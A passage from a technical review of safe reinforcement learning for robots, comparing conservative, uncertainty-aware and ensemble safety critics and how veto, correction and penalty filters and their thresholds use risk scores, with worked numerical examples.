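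An average is enough for a constraint on the whole policy, but a veto checks one action at a time. If the target for walking were 0.12, its score would be 0.077, and a filter with a threshold of 0.1 would allow a step that it would have vetoed using an ordinary critic. This error most affects actions that were common in old data but that the policy has since learned to avoid, perhaps because they were dangerous.

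The policy rarely proposes such actions, which limits the harm. But CSC's way of choosing among proposals can undo this protection. In the implementation Bharadhwaj and colleagues describe, the program draws 100 candidates and executes the one with the lowest score. An action that the policy proposes only 2% of the time has an 87% chance of appearing among 100 candidates, and if the penalty has lowered its score, the program may well choose it.

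The table covers only one update with a correct target. In later updates, the target includes the next state's average score, which the penalty has already raised. If the robot faced the same choice at every step, the excess of 0.043 would grow to about $0.043/(1-0.8)=0.21$ with a discount of 0.8. The target for walking would then be 0.17 too high, so walking's score would still be too high after subtracting 0.043. At CSC's discount of 0.99, the excess would reach about 4.3, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap scores at 1. The penalty can therefore make every action look dangerous where the policy and the data disagree over many steps. It can still make a dangerous action look too safe where they agree about later steps.

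### CSC's experiments

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested CSC on five simulated tasks, with four training runs per method. In two tasks, a point-shaped agent or a car had to cross an area with traps and died after 25 steps inside a trap. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block without toppling it in one task and without letting it leave a marked region in the other. In the fifth, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already stand. The main results used a failure-rate limit of 0.03, although the appendix gives 0.05 for the full version of the same comparison.

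The experiments compared CSC with constrained policy optimization, an unconstrained agent, the same agent with a penalty of 10 for each failure, and an agent with 20 safety critics. CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than the earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better rewards. Constrained policy optimization and the agent with 20 critics also came close to zero failures, but much later in training than CSC. Even with a limit of zero, CSC's agents failed quite a few times at the start, when the critic had seen little data. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes.

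It isn't clear that the penalty caused this improvement. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tried penalty weights of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 and found nearly the same performance with all three. In the example above, these weights would give trotting scores of 0.10, 0.55 and 5.05 before any cap, so one would expect the agents to behave quite differently.

One possible reason is that CSC allows only small changes between successive policies. If most of the buffer is recent, the ratio $\pi/\beta$ stays near 1 and the penalty has little effect. But with a weight of 5, even a ratio of 1.1 adds 0.5 to the score, so this can't be the whole explanation. Another reason may be CSC's changing threshold, which is never above 0.0003 with these settings. Almost any positive score exceeds it, so the filter mostly executes the candidate with the lowest score. Raising all the scores by the same amount would then not change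 its choice. Much of the gain may come from a safety critic that ranks actions and guides the policy's updates, whether or not the critic is conservative. A run with a penalty weight of zero would have tested this, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues don't report one.

### Comparing plain and conservative critics

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, provide part of the missing comparison. They trained agents with a plain safety critic, a conservative one, and their own Uncertain Safety Critic, which is meant to be conservative mainly where its predictions are uncertain. The agents used the critics to learn a policy under a cost limit, but the extended abstract doesn't mention the critics vetoing actions, so the comparison tests only part of what CSC does. Each cell gives the average reward followed by the average cost per episode.

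| Task and cost limit | No safety critic | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal1, 1.0 | 6.57 / 1.05 | 6.60 / 1.02 | 6.56 / 1.03 | 6.55 / 0.96 |
| CarGoal2, 5.0 | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1, 5.0 | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
| CarButton2, 5.0 | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
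| FetchReach, 5.0 | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.1 | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

Agents with the conservative critic had a lower cost than those with the plain one on only two of the six tasks, CarGoal2 and CarButton1. On HalfCheetah, a simulated runner, their cost was eight times as high. The costs vary so much that most of these differences could be due to chance, but the results give little support to the idea that the penalty alone makes an agent safer.

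Bethell and colleagues also compared the critics' predictions on CarGoal2 with the true costs. In predicting the slope of the cost, meaning how quickly it rises as the car approaches a hazard, the plain critic had an error of 0.58 and the conservative one 1.95. But the conservative critic was the best of the three at separating safe from unsafe areas, with a contrast error of 0.04 against 0.09 for the plain critic. A filter that only vetoes actions mainly needs this separation, whereas a policy that learns from the critic needs the slope to work out which way to move, which it can't do if the critic scores every nearby action at almost 1.

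### Being cautious only where the critic is uncertain

The Uncertain Safety Critic varies the penalty across recorded steps according to the critic's uncertainty about each one. For each step, the program computes how the critic's score would change if each of the network's parameters changed slightly. The uncertainty $u$ is low if other steps in the batch depend on the parameters in the same way, because they already constrain this step's score, and high if this step depends on combinations of parameters that hardly affect the others. The penalty's weight is $\log(1+u)$, doubled if the predicted cost is above the batch average. An uncertainty of 0.1 gives a weight of about 0.10, and an uncertainty of 10 gives 2.4, or 4.8 for a step with a high predicted cost.

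The penalty compares the score of the recorded action with the scores of random actions. As printed, its signs are the reverse of CSC's, so minimizing it raises the scores of recorded actions and lowers those of random ones. This would make the critic optimistic about untried actions. Implementers should check the signs against the released code.

After each update, the program also gives the most uncertain steps new targets, interpolated from similar steps with more certain predictions. Without this refinement, costs were higher on all six tasks. But if a narrow hazard lies between two safe areas, interpolation could give it too low a target.

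Bethell and colleagues report that their Uncertain Safety Critic reduces safety violations by about 40% compared with an agent without a safety critic. On CarButton1, for example, it lowered the cost from 9.50 to 6.01, or 37%, though the conservative critic lowered it further, to 5.57. They also report about 83% less error in the slope of the cost, based on a drop from 0.58 with the plain critic to 0.10 on CarGoal2. The Uncertain Safety Critic had a lower cost than the conservative critic on five tasks, but by less than 5% on two of them. Its average cost was within the limit only on CarGoal1 and the robot-arm task FetchReach. Its clearest advantage is in reward, which was higher than the conservative critic's on four tasks, including CarButton1 (6.38 compared with 5.48).

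### Using disagreement between critics

A simpler way to measure uncertainty is to train an ensemble of critics that start from different random weights. Their scores tend to be close together for actions with plenty of data and further apart for others. Suppose five critics score a familiar action at 0.09, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.11, and an unfamiliar one at 0.02, 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.23. Both averages are 0.10. Adding one standard deviation gives about 0.11 for the familiar action and 0.17 for the unfamiliar one, so a filter with a threshold of 0.15 would veto only the second. Unlike CSC's penalty, this adjustment never lowers a score below the ensemble's average.

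An ensemble takes more computing, and its critics can all be wrong in the same way. If they learn from the same buffer and it contains no falls on ice, all five may score a fast turn on ice at 0.01, and their agreement would look like certainty.

For tasks where costs accumulate, a designer can combine an ensemble with the quantile critics described earlier. Disagreement between critics reflects a lack of data, while the spread of a single critic's quantiles reflects chance in the outcome. More data will reduce the disagreement, but it won't remove the chance involved in, for example, crossing a slippery floor.

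COX-Q uses both kinds of spread. On tasks with frequent costs, it puts the quantiles from all its cost critics in one list, discards the lowest ones and averages the rest. Suppose one critic predicts costs of 0, 0, 5, 10 and 25 for five equally likely outcomes, and another predicts 0, 0, 10, 20 and 30. The average of all ten is 10, but discarding two of the zeros raises it to 12.5. Discarding more of the low values makes the estimate more cautious.

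On the navigation tasks, Li and colleagues discarded no values, because discarding too many slowed learning when rewards and costs were rare. They instead updated the policy using an upper bound on the tail average. In the example, the critics' highest quantiles are 25 and 30, with an average of 27.5 and a standard deviation of 2.5. Adding one standard deviation to the average gives 30. The same calculation for the next quantile gives 20, so the cautious average for the worst 40% of outcomes is 25.

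Over ten training runs per method, COX-Q's bias on these tasks shrank towards zero, and its average cost settled below the limit of 10. The other off-policy methods were either too cautious or unstable. But the underestimates remained early in training, when a robot most needs protection. Li and colleagues name the reliability of the uncertainty estimate as their main limitation. All the critics learn from the same combined list, so they receive similar updates and may give estimates that are too similar for actions just outside the data. Li and colleagues suggest adding fixed random components to keep the critics different.

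A designer can also make the policy's updates more cautious without changing the critic. *SHAPO* (Mani, Pequignot and colleagues, 2026) computes each update at slightly altered policy weights, which gives rare unsafe actions more influence. The paper reports better safety and task performance on several simulated control tasks.

### Adding cost near remembered failures

Gao and colleagues raise the predicted cost only in places that resemble past violations. Their method, MICE, keeps a memory of recent states in which the agent incurred a cost. For each new state, the program finds the ten most similar states in the memory and adds up their similarity,

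$$K = \frac{0.001}{d^2+0.001},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the two states after a random projection to fewer dimensions. An identical state counts as 1, a state at a distance of 0.03 as about 0.5, and one at 0.1 as only 0.09. The square root of the sum, rescaled to keep training stable, becomes an extra cost in the Bellman target.

The program regularly compares the critic's predictions with the costs of recent episodes. It increases the weight of the extra cost if the predictions are too low and reduces the weight if they are too high. The weight also shrinks over time, so that the predictions end up close to the true cost instead of permanently above it.

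Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks and four simulated running robots, with six training runs each. Its bias was close to zero, and it exceeded the cost limit much less than the comparison methods while earning similar rewards. On the running robots, the average cost stayed below the limit throughout training.

Gao and colleagues also replaced MICE's extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced the reward, and the agent with a constant of 5 broke the limit more often than the one with 3. A constant raises the predicted cost everywhere, so it doesn't help the policy distinguish which places to avoid. This fits the results for CSC's penalty weight, where more pessimism didn't make the agent safer. However, MICE can add cost only near violations that the agent has already experienced. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing recordings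 when unsafe experience is too hard to collect.

### When caution prevents learning

Failures eventually correct an underestimate, but a vetoed action adds no evidence to the buffer. Overestimates can therefore last much longer than underestimates.

CSC's penalty can even make them grow. Suppose the filter has a threshold of 0.1 and vetoes trotting, which has a score of 0.15 and a true risk of 0.05. From then on, the robot only walks. Once the buffer is five times as large, trotting makes up 6% of the data instead of 30%. If the policy still proposes it 60% of the time, the formula gives a score of $0.05+0.1\times(10-1)=0.95$, even though trotting has caused no more falls. CSC also uses the risk score to update the policy, which makes the policy propose trotting less often. This brings the score back to 0.05, but only once the policy proposes trotting just 6% of the time.

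Bharadhwaj and colleagues point out that a very high penalty weight could stop the agent, because no action would pass the filter and the program would draw new ones forever. CSC avoids this by drawing at most 100 candidates, but if none passes, the agent executes an action that the critic has rated too dangerous.

Caution can also trap the policy in a poor solution. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* describes how heavy penalties for early violations can do this and deter the agent from exploring risky regions with high rewards. It proposes adding learned safety information to the state that the policy receives, so that the policy can tell risky situations apart instead of avoiding them all.

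Hesitant behavior does not always make a robot safer, either. In a driving simulator, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with an agent that had the same type of critic but explored differently. In 2,000 test runs of an overtaking task, the other agent exceeded the 60-second time limit 887 times, while COX-Q never did. The two had almost the same number of collisions, 97 and 99. Each agent was trained only once, so the size of the gap in timeouts may not be typical.

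Correcting an overestimate requires letting the robot execute actions that the filter would veto. A designer can do this where falls do little damage and add the results to the buffer. If the true risk of a fall is the same on every attempt, 30 trots without a fall are enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1. For a threshold of 0.01, it takes about 300 trots without a fall to reach the same confidence.

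## Using the score: veto, correction or penalty

A risk score protects a robot only if a program acts on it. The program can reject the proposed action and sample another, adjust the action until its score is low enough, or use the score to retrain the policy. The robot can behave quite differently under each of these responses, even with the same critic.

Suppose a walking robot's policy chooses among five speeds. The critic gives a speed of $u$ meters per second a risk score of $0.2u^2$. With a threshold of 0.10, speeds up to about 0.71 m/s pass.

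| Speed (m/s) | Probability under the policy | Risk score | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.008 | Passes |
| 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.032 | Passes |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.072 | Passes |
| 0.8 | 0.40 | 0.128 | Fails |
| 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.200 | Fails |

### Veto by resampling

The simplest veto draws actions from the policy one at a time and executes the first that passes. This amounts to removing the failing actions from the policy and scaling up the rest, a rule that Srinivasan and colleagues write as

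$$\bar\pi(a\mid s) \propto \begin{cases}\pi(a\mid s) & \text{if } Q_C(s,a)\le\epsilon,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the threshold. In the example, the robot walks at 0.6 m/s with probability 0.57, at 0.4 with probability 0.29 and at 0.2 with probability 0.14.

During fine-tuning, SQRL approximates this rule by drawing several actions, masking the unsafe ones and picking one of the others according to its probability under the policy. If the batch contains each of the five speeds once, the chances are the same as above. The paper describes the weights as proportional to the "log probability", but this doesn't work if taken literally. Logarithms of small probabilities are large negative numbers, so dividing each by their sum would favor the rarest speed, 0.2 m/s, with a chance of 43%. A large batch already contains common actions more often than rare ones, so weighting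 by probability again would raise the chance of 0.6 m/s from 57% to 76%. In that case, giving every remaining candidate an equal chance reproduces the masked policy.

CSC executes the lowest-scoring of 100 candidates, so the robot would almost certainly walk at 0.2 m/s, although 0.6 m/s would have been acceptable. When no candidate passes, as is likely if the policy has learned dangerous habits, both methods execute the least risky one. If only 1% of the policy's proposals pass, 100 draws will contain no acceptable action 37% of the time.

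### How resampling exploits errors

A large number of candidates also gives the critic many chances to make a mistake. Suppose every available action has a true risk of 0.10, the threshold is 0.05, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.04. A single action scores below 0.05 if its error is more than 1.25 standard deviations downward, which happens with probability 0.106, or about 11%. For 100 candidates, the probability that at least one passes is

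$$1-(1-0.106)^{100} \approx 0.99999.$$

The filter should have rejected all 100 actions, but it almost always passes at least one, and the action executed still has a true risk of 0.10. The lowest of the 100 scores averages about zero. Stopping at the first passing action doesn't solve the problem, because finding one takes only nine or ten draws on average.

Real critics rarely make independent errors, because a neural network tends to make similar mistakes about similar actions. If all 100 candidates share the same error, the chance that any of them passes falls back to 11%, however many the program draws. With a correlation of 0.5 between any two errors, it is about 75%. Correlation therefore makes it less likely that any candidate passes because of an error, but if the shared error makes the critic underestimate the risk by enough, every candidate passes and drawing more can't help.

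Resampling does reduce risk when the actions differ in true risk. If their true risks also vary with a standard deviation of 0.04 around 0.10, and the errors are independent, the candidate with the lowest of 100 scores has an average true risk of about 0.03. The critic's score for it is still far too low, at zero or less.

A second critic can reduce the exploitation. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), a study of autonomous driving, uses the larger of two critics' scores to avoid underestimating violations. If the critics' errors were independent, this would lower the chance that at least one of the 100 candidates in the first example passes, but only to 67%. Letting the first critic choose a candidate and the second check only that one would be more effective, because the chosen candidate would pass the second check 11% of the time. Two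 critics trained on the same buffer will share some errors, so the benefit would be smaller than these figures suggest.

### Correcting the proposed action

Correction starts from the proposed action and changes it until the score is acceptable. The critic is a neural network, so a program can compute its gradient with respect to the action, which shows how the score would respond to a small change in each motor command. The Unrolling Safety Layer, a method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*, propose, repeats the update

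$$a \leftarrow a - \frac{\eta}{Z}\,\nabla_a Q_C(s,a)$$

while the score is above the threshold. Here $Z$ is the largest absolute component of the gradient, so the command that affects the score most changes by exactly $\eta$ per step and the others change by less. The method uses $\eta=0.05$ and at most 20 steps, enough to bring a command from its maximum of 1 down to 0.

If the robot proposes 0.8 m/s, the first step reduces the speed to 0.75 m/s, which scores 0.113, and the second reduces it to 0.70 m/s, which scores 0.098. The robot then walks at 0.70 m/s, faster than under any of the vetoes, because the correction can set speeds between the policy's five choices.

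With more than one motor, the updates may miss the best acceptable action or find no acceptable action. They tend to work when the proposed action is close to a good one. Correction also depends on the critic's slope, which the conservative critic in the previous section estimated badly. Dividing by $Z$ makes every step the same size, even where the critic is almost flat and the direction of its gradient is mostly noise. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) replaces the repeated steps with a single formula for the smallest change, a quadratic program like those in the section on control barrier functions. The method makes a smaller correction when the critics in its ensemble disagree, so designers should check that it still intervenes enough in unfamiliar states.

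A filter can also switch to a fallback policy whenever a proposed action fails its check. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Oh, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared this with correction on a simulated quadruped while a learned opponent disturbed it. Both filters used the same kind of reachability critic. Over 50 trials, the robot stayed safe in 100% with correction, 38% with switching and 16% without a filter. Correction also changed the proposed actions much less. But the switching filter intervened only when the predicted margin would become negative, while the correcting filter also limited how quickly the margin could shrink. This earlier intervention probably left more room for errors in the critic, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from correcting actions instead of replacing them.

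### Training a policy together with its filter

Wu and colleagues used this kind of correction in a game between two Unitree Go2 quadrupeds. Each robot tries to be the first to reach the opposite end of a 5.2 by 3 meter field. It loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision.

The Safety to Competence (S2C) method has two training stages. In the first, a safety critic and a fallback policy learn in simulation against an adversary that tries to make the robot fail. In the second, the task policies learn to win while a filter checks every action. To keep a policy from specializing against one opponent, S2C sometimes pairs it with earlier versions of the policies. The filter takes a fixed number of gradient steps to search for an action that is close to the proposed one and has an acceptable critic score. If it finds none, the fallback policy acts. The filter stays on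 after training.

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four ways of training a policy without a filter. They also tested these policies with S2C's filter added after training. The table shows the results of a tournament between all nine versions, with five training runs per method and 31,200 games per version.

| Training method | Wins without filter | Safe games without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games with filter |
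|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | – | – | 76.5% | 90.0% |
| Ending the episode at a violation | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty in the reward | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| Constrained policy optimization | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Adaptive Lagrangian penalty | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

Adding the filter after training made all four policies safer but hardly changed how often they won. Wu and colleagues explain that these policies had never learned to work with the filter and repeatedly proposed actions that it had to change. S2C was about as safe as the safest of them and won far more often. In the tournament, the win rate of S2C's strongest opponent against it was 11 percentage points higher than that opponent's loss rate. For the other versions, the same gap was 54 to 75 points.

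In a second game, one robot attacked and the other defended. Adding the filter to the policy trained by ending episodes at violations cut its win rate from 68.1% to 46.0%, while its share of safe games stayed at about 69%. A filter that works well with one finished policy therefore may not improve another.

S2C was also the most successful method in tests with a physical robot and a human opponent. It achieved its goal in seven of ten rounds in each role, and was safe in eight rounds as attacker and nine as defender. The next best method achieved its goal in five rounds as attacker and six as defender, but chance could easily explain the difference. Constrained policy optimization was safe in all ten rounds as defender, but only because the robot wandered across the field without challenging the human, and it never won.

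Wu and colleagues also prove that if both filters are perfect, training can in principle reach policies that no opponent who plays safely can exploit. S2C's filter was imperfect, and the robot still broke a rule in one in ten simulated games. The tournament included no version that learned with a resampling filter, so its results are stronger evidence for training with a filter than for gradient correction in particular.

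### Penalizing risk in the policy's objective

A penalty leaves the proposed action alone and changes the policy that will make later proposals. If $Q$ is the ordinary reward critic, the program looks for a policy that solves

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,a)-\lambda\,(Q_C(s,a)-\epsilon)\big].$$

The number $\lambda$ is a Lagrange multiplier, which sets how much reward the policy should give up to reduce risk. The program alternates between improving the policy for the current multiplier and updating the multiplier with a step size $\eta_\lambda$:

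$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\;\lambda+\eta_\lambda\,\big(\mathbb{E}[Q_C(s,a)]-\epsilon\big)\big\}.$$

The penalty grows when the average risk is above the limit and shrinks when it is below. The multiplier update in the appendix of Bharadhwaj and colleagues' paper has the opposite sign from the one their objective implies, so implementing it as printed would reduce the penalty when the policy was too dangerous.

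In the example, suppose the reward value of a speed is the speed itself, the multiplier starts at zero, and the policy always switches at once to the best speed for the current multiplier. With CSC's step size of 0.04, the multiplier rises by $0.04\times(0.20-0.10)=0.004$ per update while the robot walks at 1.0 m/s. After about 700 updates, the multiplier reaches 2.8 and the robot slows to 0.8 m/s. After another 700, it reaches 3.6 and the robot first slows to 0.6 m/s. A veto would have blocked both 1.0 and 0.8 m/s from the first step.

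After that the multiplier falls again, and the policy alternates between 0.6 and 0.8 m/s. Half of its steps have a risk of 0.072 and half have 0.128, so the average is 0.10 and the policy meets its limit. A filter with the same threshold would still veto half of its actions. Real training would follow a different schedule. CSC, for example, divides the multiplier by $1-\gamma$ when it updates the policy, which makes the penalty 100 times as strong at its discount of 0.99.

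### Combining the methods

A veto takes effect immediately, but it works only if some available action passes the critic's check, and it doesn't change the policy. A penalty trains the policy to choose passing actions more often, though the robot may violate the constraint many times before training converges. SQRL and CSC therefore use both. Srinivasan and colleagues compared SQRL with several methods, one of which started from the same pretrained policy but used the critic's score only as a penalty. In the navigation task, all the methods learned to perform well, but only SQRL was safe while learning. This suggests that the veto matters early in training, although the penalty-only method also applied its penalty in a different part of the algorithm than SQRL did.

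The Unrolling Safety Layer combines correction with a penalty that applies only above the threshold. Its policy minimizes

$$-Q(s,a)+\kappa\,\max\{0,\;Q_C(s,a)-\epsilon\},$$

with $\kappa$ fixed at 5. If the walking robot can choose any speed, the best one under this penalty is 0.71 m/s, right at the threshold. An ordinary penalty of $5\,Q_C$ also charges for acceptable risk, and the best speed falls to 0.5. But $\kappa$ has to be at least as large as the Lagrange multiplier the task would need, here about 3.5. With $\kappa=3$, the policy would prefer 0.83 m/s and rely on the correction to slow it down. In practice nobody knows the required value in advance, and the policy is only an approximation, which is why the method still corrects its actions.

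If the policy can't change at all, a designer can combine several kinds of filter. In their master's thesis, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) keep the task policy frozen. Their system accepts the policy's actions at low risk, corrects them slightly at moderate risk, and hands control to a recovery policy at high risk. Collision rates fell in a maze and in two robot-arm tasks. The correction and the recovery policy worked best together because they dealt with different stages of danger.

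None of these combinations protects against an error that all their parts share. The survey *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that an imperfect critic weakens the safety guarantee. For example, if the critic scores a dangerous shortcut at 0.02, the penalty barely discourages it, the correction leaves it unchanged and the veto lets it through.

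## Setting and adapting the veto threshold

A veto threshold of 0.05 would limit the robot to failing in at most 5% of its attempts if the score were accurate, undiscounted and computed for the exact policy and filter that will run, because the first action's score would then be the probability of failure for the whole attempt. But most of the critics described so far use a discount, and some assume that the robot will behave more safely later than it actually will, so the threshold doesn't guarantee that limit.

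### How small risks add up

Take again the walking robot that never falls on slow steps, but let each fast step now carry a risk of 0.01. A critic that assumes the safest later behavior scores every fast step at 0.01, so a filter with a threshold of 0.05 passes them all. The probability of a fall within 100 fast steps is

$$1-0.99^{100} \approx 0.63.$$

Every single score was correct, but nothing in the filter adds them up.

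One remedy is to divide the acceptable risk among the steps. A designer who accepts a 5% risk over 100 steps can set the threshold at $0.05/100=0.0005$. An accurate undiscounted score is at least the probability of failing at the next step, because a failed state scores 1, so the threshold also limits that probability. By the union bound, the probability of failing at at least one of the 100 steps is no more than the sum of the per-step probabilities, which is at most 5%. This limit may not hold if the robot ever executes an action that scores above the threshold, for example because no candidate passes.

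This threshold vetoes every fast step, so the robot can only walk slowly, but five fast steps and 95 slow ones would carry a total risk of 4.9%, which is within the limit. Dividing the risk equally wastes the risk allotted to steps that don't use it. The critic must also be accurate to about four decimal places, and confirming a risk below 0.0005 with 95% confidence takes about 6,000 attempts without a failure.

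An allowance for the whole attempt wastes less. Let $V^*(s)$ be the score of the safest action in state $s$. If the critic assumes the safest later behavior, an action's score $Q^*(s,a)$ is the average of $V^*$ in the next state. The difference $Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$ is then the extra risk of choosing that action over the safest one, and adding up these differences gives

$$P(\text{failure within } n \text{ steps}) \;\le\; V^*(s_0) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t<n}\big(Q^*(s_t,a_t)-V^*(s_t)\big)\right],$$

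where the sum stops at a failure. The filter can subtract each action's extra risk from an allowance of 0.05 and pass only what the remainder covers. The robot can then take five fast steps wherever they bring the most reward. After that it takes the safest action, which costs nothing, so it always has a permitted action. But the total is only as good as the scores. If the critic rates a fast step at 0.002 instead of 0.01, the filter allows 25 of them, with a combined risk of 22%.

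### Thresholds chosen by trial

Researchers have mostly treated the threshold as a setting to tune. Srinivasan and colleagues tested its effect on their navigation task, where the agent can go between the two lava pits or take a longer path around them. The agent took the longer path at a threshold of 0.05 but went straight between the pits at 0.2, even though its movements were noisy. It made the same choices in repeated trials.

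The threshold therefore changed the agent's behavior in the expected direction. But Srinivasan and colleagues show only the paths for this comparison, which doesn't establish that the agent with the higher threshold fell in at most 20% of its attempts. The task's discount of 0.65 also makes that limit doubtful. A fall that is certain to happen but four steps away scores 0.18, so a threshold of 0.2 allows it, whereas a threshold of 0.05 blocks such falls up to six steps away. The higher threshold accepts more risk and also leaves less time to react.

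Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned the discount and the threshold together for each task. The table gives their values for the version of Recovery RL with a learned recovery policy. The last two columns are calculated from each pair of values, assuming an accurate critic. They show how far ahead the filter would veto an inevitable failure, and what constant risk per step would give a critic value equal to the threshold.

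| Task | Discount | Threshold | Certain failure vetoed up to | Constant risk per step at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation 1 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 5 steps ahead | 10.7% |
| Navigation 2 | 0.65 | 0.20 | 3 steps ahead | 13.5% |
| Maze | 0.50 | 0.15 | 2 steps ahead | 17.6% |
| Object Extraction | 0.75 | 0.25 | 4 steps ahead | 11.1% |
| Object Extraction, moving obstacle | 0.85 | 0.35 | 6 steps ahead | 9.5% |
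| Maze with camera images | 0.65 | 0.10 | 5 steps ahead | 6.0% |
| Surgical robot | 0.55 | 0.05 | 5 steps ahead | 4.3% |

The supplement prints the threshold for the image maze as "0, 1", but it lists 0.1 for the comparison methods, which were meant to share the setting. A second version of Recovery RL, which plans its recovery with a learned dynamics model, uses the same pairs for the first three tasks. For the next three, it uses (0.85, 0.35), (0.85, 0.25), and (0.60, 0.05).

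All of these thresholds would be too high as failure rates. A robot with a constant 10.7% risk per step would fail within ten steps 68% of the time, and the Navigation 1 filter would still let it continue. The filter works in Navigation 1 because danger in a maze is concentrated near the walls, where scores rise steeply. The threshold in effect sets how close the robot can get to a wall before the recovery policy takes over.

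For the same reason, the exact value may not matter much. Thananjeyan and colleagues varied the threshold in Object Extraction, with ten training runs per setting. At a fixed discount, Recovery RL kept violations fairly low and still completed the task over a range of thresholds. The methods that subtract a penalty from the reward were more sensitive to the penalty's weight. The result covers only one task, in which the threshold marks out a distance from blocks, and the exact value may matter more where risk builds up gradually. The tuning also relied on counting successes and violations on the task itself, which a designer can't do safely on a fragile robot.

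Sue, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter*, tried to derive the threshold instead. Their score works like a safety margin, in that higher is safer. In each safe step the robot earns a reward between 0 and 1, which grows with its distance from failure. If it fails at time $t$, it receives

$$-\frac{1}{\gamma^{t}(1-\gamma)}.$$

Discounting shrinks an ordinary failure penalty until a distant failure hardly counts. Dividing the penalty by $\gamma^t$ cancels the discount, so the penalty always outweighs the rewards a robot can collect before an unavoidable failure. A perfectly trained critic then scores safe states above zero and states where failure is unavoidable below zero, so the right threshold is zero.

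Trained critics needed a much higher threshold. In a simulation of a car that had to steer around a forbidden region, a parameter search selected 67.38. At this threshold, the filtered car was safe in every test episode over ten runs, but its average return was 7.1. The unfiltered policy had an average return of 46.4 and was safe in fewer than 2% of episodes. Raising the threshold made the car safer and reduced its reward, as the analysis predicts.

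Sue and colleagues then trained a filter in simulation for a soft silicone limb that had to stay within 30 degrees of vertical. The simulator's predictions were off by about 15 degrees. On the real limb, the filter needed a threshold of 90, at which it kept the limb within the boundary but was very conservative. Raising the threshold from 0 to 90 compensates for errors of unknown size, and the same value can't be reused on another robot because the highest possible score depends on the discount and episode length.

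### Letting the threshold follow the failure rate

A fixed threshold takes no account of how often the robot is actually failing. In CSC, Bharadhwaj and colleagues adjust it using the failure rate $f$ in the previous round of training episodes:

$$\epsilon = (1-g)(\chi - f).$$

Here $\chi$ is the accepted failure rate and $g$ is the discount. With $g=0.99$ and $\chi=0.03$, a recent failure rate $f$ of 0.02 gives a threshold of 0.0001. A rate of 0.05 gives −0.0002, which no action can pass because scores are never negative. The program then chooses the least risky candidate. In the first round it sets $f$ equal to $\chi$, so training starts with a threshold of zero.

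The factor $1-g$ comes from CSC's limit on each policy update, which requires the old policy's failure rate plus $1/(1-g)$ times the new policy's average extra risk to stay below $\chi$. An action's extra risk is its score minus the old policy's average score in the same state. The filter, however, compares the whole score with the resulting threshold, which is stricter than necessary because the score is never smaller than the extra risk. For example, in a state where the old policy's average score is 0.02, an action with a score of 0.01 would make the robot safer than before, but a filter with a threshold of 0.0001 vetoes it.

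The measured failure rate is also noisy. In a round of 20 episodes, it can be 0 or 0.05 but nothing in between, so the threshold jumps between 0.0003 and −0.0002 even if the true rate stays at 0.03. Implementers should also check how the code computes this rate, because the printed algorithm sums each round's failures, while the text calls the result an average. With three failures in 100 episodes, the sum would be 3 instead of 0.03, and the threshold would be negative after almost any failure.

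### Spending a cost budget

Where violations don't end the attempt, the threshold can depend on how much cost the robot has already incurred. Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to agents that adapt to a new task by reading a record of their earlier attempts, without any change to their network weights. Their shield computes the margin

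$$b(s,a) = B - Q_C(s,a),$$

where $B$ is the budget minus the costs so far in the episode, and $Q_C$ is the highest estimate of future cost from an ensemble of critics. If an agent with a budget of 15 has incurred a cost of 9, it has 6 left. An action with a predicted future cost of 4 has a margin of 2, while one with a predicted cost of 8 has a margin of −2.

A hard filter would remove every action with a negative margin and, if none remained, choose the action with the lowest predicted cost. Kwon and colleagues prefer a soft version, because a small error in the critic can put an action on the wrong side of a sharp limit. Their soft shield multiplies an action's weight by $e^{-x}$ if its predicted cost exceeds the remaining budget by $x$, so an excess of 2 multiplies the weight by 0.14. If one of eight sampled actions fits the budget and the other seven each exceed it by 2, the shield still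 picks one of the seven 49% of the time.

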